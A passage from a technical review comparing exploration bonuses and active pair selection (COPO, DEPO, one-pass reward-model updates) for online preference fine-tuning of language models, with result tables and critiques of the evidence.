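COPO's bonus adds a gradient term equal to α times the average, over the policy's own responses, of ∇ log π(a|x)/√(N + λ), where N is the response's count. A response with a count of 1 therefore gets about ten times the weight of one with a count of 100. In DEPO's loss, by contrast, a pair with ten times the median norm has q = 0.2, which changes its weight in the gradient by at most 22%.

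### Counting with coin flips

Long responses rarely recur, so nearly all literal counts would be 0 or 1. COPO instead uses a coin-flipping network, a method from earlier reinforcement learning work, to estimate a count from similar responses.

For every response the policy generated, the program draws 20 random coin flips, each recorded as 1 or −1. A small network receives the frozen model's last hidden state for that response and learns to predict the 20 flips by least squares. If a response occurs n times, with new flips each time, the best prediction for each of the 20 positions is the average of its n flips. An average of n flips has a mean square of 1/n, so the mean square of the network's 20 outputs estimates 1/n, and its square root estimates the bonus 1/√n.

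A response that occurs once gives a value of 1, and one that occurs 100 times gives about 0.1. With only 20 coins, the estimate for a response that occurs many times is typically off by about 16%, even if the network fits perfectly.

The network has layers of 32 and 20 units, or about 132,000 weights. Each round has about 20,000 responses and so 400,000 coin flips, which is more than the network can memorise. It therefore has to give similar responses similar outputs, which lets it estimate a count for a new response from similar ones. But the outputs also shrink towards zero wherever the network fails to learn the flips. Since a large count also produces small outputs, an unusual response may be mistaken for a familiar one.

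COPO counts the responses the policy generates, including those that don't end up in a comparison. Like SELM, it keeps only the best and worst of three responses to each prompt, so a new response that ranks in the middle adds to the count even though DPO never trains on it.

### Updating the reward model in one pass

An algorithm that uses earlier labels to choose each pair needs an up-to-date reward model. Refitting the model by maximum likelihood after every label means going through all the earlier labels again, so the total work for T labels grows like T² log T. Li and colleagues instead update the model with one step per label.

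A new label y on a pair with feature difference z has the gradient g = (σ(θ·z) − y) z. The updated weights are

θ − η (H + η σ′(θ·z) z zᵀ)⁻¹ g,

where η is a fixed step size and H is the slope-weighted matrix of past comparisons. If the result lies outside the allowed range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point. It then adds the new comparison to H, using the slope at the updated weights, and discards the label. The time per label and the total memory no longer depend on how many labels there have been.

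The matrix H stands in for the discarded labels by making weights harder to move if many comparisons have tested them. In the two-feature example, if the ten comparisons on politeness were all close and λ = 1, H has entries of 3.5 for politeness and 1 for accuracy. A label on the mixed pair (0.6, 0.8) then moves the accuracy weight 4.7 times as far as the politeness weight. An ordinary gradient step would move it only 1.3 times as far.

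During training, the algorithm searches the whole pool for the prompt and pair with the largest norm, computed from H instead of Σ. The final policy uses the average of all the weight vectors so far, and its shortfall is of order d/√(κT). If users see the responses, Li and colleagues instead use the rule of Maximum-Informative-Pair, with H in place of Σ. This change lowers the rule's regret bound from d√T/κ to d√(T/κ).

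For the 4,096 features of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the implementation avoids storing H by approximating the step with three rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only matrix-vector products. Each update is a combination of three vectors, so it can reflect only a small part of what the full matrix would contain.

### Choosing pairs by their norm

The experiment by Li and colleagues is the clearest test of the norm because it varies how pairs are selected separately from how the model is fitted. Each selection method chose 6,400 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the reward model then predicted the preferred response in unseen pairs. The results are averages over five runs.

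| Choice of pairs | Accuracy, maximum likelihood | Accuracy, one-pass updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.5 ± 0.5% | 69.0 ± 0.6% |
| Most uncertain | 69.8 ± 0.4% | 70.4 ± 0.3% |

Choosing uncertain pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 points with one-pass updates, well beyond the spread between runs, but by only 0.3 points with maximum likelihood, which could easily be chance. The full method matched passive learning while using about 21% as many labels. With uncertain pairs chosen in both cases, training took 1,489 seconds with one-pass updates and 4,982 seconds with maximum likelihood.

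Some of the new updates' measured advantage may come from comparing them with a basic optimiser. In a separate test on randomly chosen data, Li and colleagues added Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, to both the one-pass method and maximum likelihood. The one-pass method still did better, but by less.

They also simulated a chat service with a 1-billion-parameter policy that wrote 64 responses to each prompt. Showing the most uncertain pair among the plausible best responses led to higher rewards than showing a random pair, the top two, or the best and the worst. Similar rules did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which used DPO to train the policy directly on the selected pairs. The chat simulation instead used the pairs to train a separate reward model, which was then used to train the policy.

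### Results for DEPO

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All four methods ran for three rounds with the same prompts, the same way of sampling pairs and the same reward model as simulated labeller. AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, uses a different judge from the training labeller. The other two columns use the training labeller, the first on held-out prompts similar to those in training and the second on AlpacaEval's prompts.

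| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 0.4 |
| SE-POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |

DEPO led in every column, but by only 0.4 to 1.5 points over SE-POPO. The methods scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning. DEPO and XPO both scored 78.4% on school mathematics problems, and all four methods were within 0.2 points of each other on a broad test of academic knowledge.

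The paper doesn't define its ± figures, which probably understate the variation between runs. On AlpacaEval's prompts, DEPO with its default settings had an average reward of 0.66 in the main comparison but 0.21 in a test of different sampling policies. XPO scored 0.64 and SE-POPO 0.60, so DEPO's rank depends on which result is used.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether DEPO's comparisons covered more directions than DPO's. They report an effective dimension, as a share of all 512 dimensions, of 0.81 for DEPO and 0.73 for DPO, where 1 means the feature differences vary equally in every direction. They also report that the ten strongest directions account for 59% of the total variation under DEPO and 69% under DPO. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because if ten directions account for 59% of the variation, their formula gives an effective dimension of at most 29, or 0.06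 of 512. The second set still suggests somewhat broader coverage with DEPO, although most of the variation is in a few directions under both methods.

The largest gains came on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The program that passed more tests won each comparison. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, while XPO, the next best method, solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%. The gain on hard problems was only 0.3 percentage points, though one might expect it to be the largest if the bonus helped by finding rare solutions. The paper does not report the spread of these results.

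q changes a training step so little that it is hard to attribute differences of this size to the norm. Running DEPO with q set to zero and everything else unchanged would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that experiment. SE-POPO is the closest substitute, but its extra term pushes in the opposite direction in the published formulas.

### Results for COPO

Bai and colleagues ran three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The simulated labeller was PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the benchmark's correction for response length.

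| Model and method | Corrected, round 1 | Corrected, round 3 | Raw, round 3 | Average length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 30.9 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 1,930 |
| Llama, SELM | 31.1 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 1,948 |
| Llama, COPO | 33.7 | 35.5 | 32.9 | 1,930 |
| Zephyr, DPO | 20.5 | 22.2 | 19.9 | 1,717 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.5 | 24.3 | 21.1 | 1,694 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 1,739 |

On Llama, COPO beat SELM by 0.9 points after the length correction but trailed by 1.8 points before it. Bai and colleagues report no measure of spread. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone can give each win rate a standard error of up to 1.7 points. COPO's lead over SELM on Zephyr was larger, at 2.7 points. In the last Zephyr round, however, the average length of COPO's responses grew from 1,655 to 1,739, and its length-corrected win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suspect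 that the bonus favours longer responses because they look new.

COPO's lead over DPO shrank between the first and third rounds, from 5.9 points to 4.7 on Zephyr and from 2.8 to 2.4 on Llama. Every method starts the first round by generating responses from the same model, so better exploration can't explain the lead after that round. Either the bonus helped in some other way, or the difference came from the training set-up. COPO trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), while the results for DPO and SELM came from training all the weights.

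Another test, which used only 20% of the dataset, gives better evidence that exploration helps. COPO's lead over DPO on Llama grew from 1.7 points after the first round to 3.6 after the third, and its final lead over SELM was 2.6 points. One would expect this pattern if the bonus improved the data from round to round and mattered more when data was scarce.

Bai and colleagues also tried best-of-5 sampling for the second response, one of the heuristics that Xiong and colleagues suggested. This raised online DPO's score from 33.2 to 34.1, about 40% of COPO's gain, without measuring uncertainty. COPO generated responses at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so its sampling had little randomness.

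Replacing the labeller raised scores more than adding a bonus did. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of PairRM, SELM rose from 34.7 to 39.2 and COPO from 35.5 to 41.8. A developer with a limited budget might do better to improve the labels first. COPO's lead over SELM also grew from 0.9 to 2.6 points, which suggests that exploration helps more when the labels on unfamiliar responses are accurate.

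### How strong the bonus should be

Both teams found that a medium-strength bonus worked best. On Llama, COPO ended at 33.8 with α = 0.01, 35.5 with α = 0.1 and 34.8 with α = 0.5. The weakest setting was close to plain DPO, as expected. The sweep used the same benchmark as the main comparison, so picking the best of the three makes COPO look slightly better than it is. For Zephyr, Bai and colleagues used α = 0.01.

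DEPO's sweep over α is harder to interpret. The best setting was √T. At a tenth of that value, the average reward on held-out prompts was −3.89, compared with −1.94 at the best setting and −2.36 for DPO, which has no exploration term. Weakening that term should bring the result closer to DPO's, but the reward fell far below it. Doubling α also did worse than DPO. Either the method is very sensitive to α, or results vary between runs by more than the differences between methods.

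Zhang and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 for the scale of q and found that 0.02 did best on their measure of how useful the comparisons were. They also varied the KL coefficient β, and the final win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts was 92.3% for β = 0.1, 92.8% for β = 0.03 and 92.1% for β = 0.01. Theory suggests that a bonus should help more when β is small, but testing this would also require results for DPO at each value.

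All these gains are much smaller than the tenfold reduction in labels that Asghari and colleagues measured using an ensemble and frequent updates to both models.

### Labels from people

None of these experiments used human labels for the pairs. DEPO and COPO used reward models to label chat responses, and DEPO used test cases to label programs. Li and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but according to their appendix, the labels come from GPT-4's scores.

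*ActiveDPO* (2025) uses two datasets that people labelled, one with summaries of Reddit posts and one with long answers to questions. But the policy writes new, unlabelled responses in every round, so a reward model trained on human preferences has to score them. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), Zhao and Jun avoid this problem by choosing pairs from existing preference datasets. They argue that D- and G-optimal designs are poorly suited to preferences, and their own selection rules needed fewer labels than existing methods. Their experiments test the choice of pairs, but not whether a bonus leads a policy to discover better responses. There seems to be no published test in which people labelled responses as a policy with a covariance-based bonus produced them.

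Simulated labellers probably make the bonus look more effective than it would be with human labellers. DEPO's labeller is a reward model built on Llama 3, and DEPO's features are hidden states from another Llama 3 model. If the labeller scores responses with a linear layer on its own hidden states, as most reward models do, its preferences are probably closer to linear in DEPO's features than a person's.

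A reward model that always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred also gives consistent labels, so one comparison in a new direction is enough to show which response is better. People's choices are noisier, so each new direction would take more labels to resolve.

A first test with people could be fairly small. It would need 12,800 labels for one run with random pairs and one with uncertain pairs, if each used 6,400 labels as Li and colleagues did. If people's labels gave the same gain of 1.5 points and the same spread between runs, the gain would be about twice the typical chance difference between two such runs. That would be suggestive, but convincing evidence would take several repeats.
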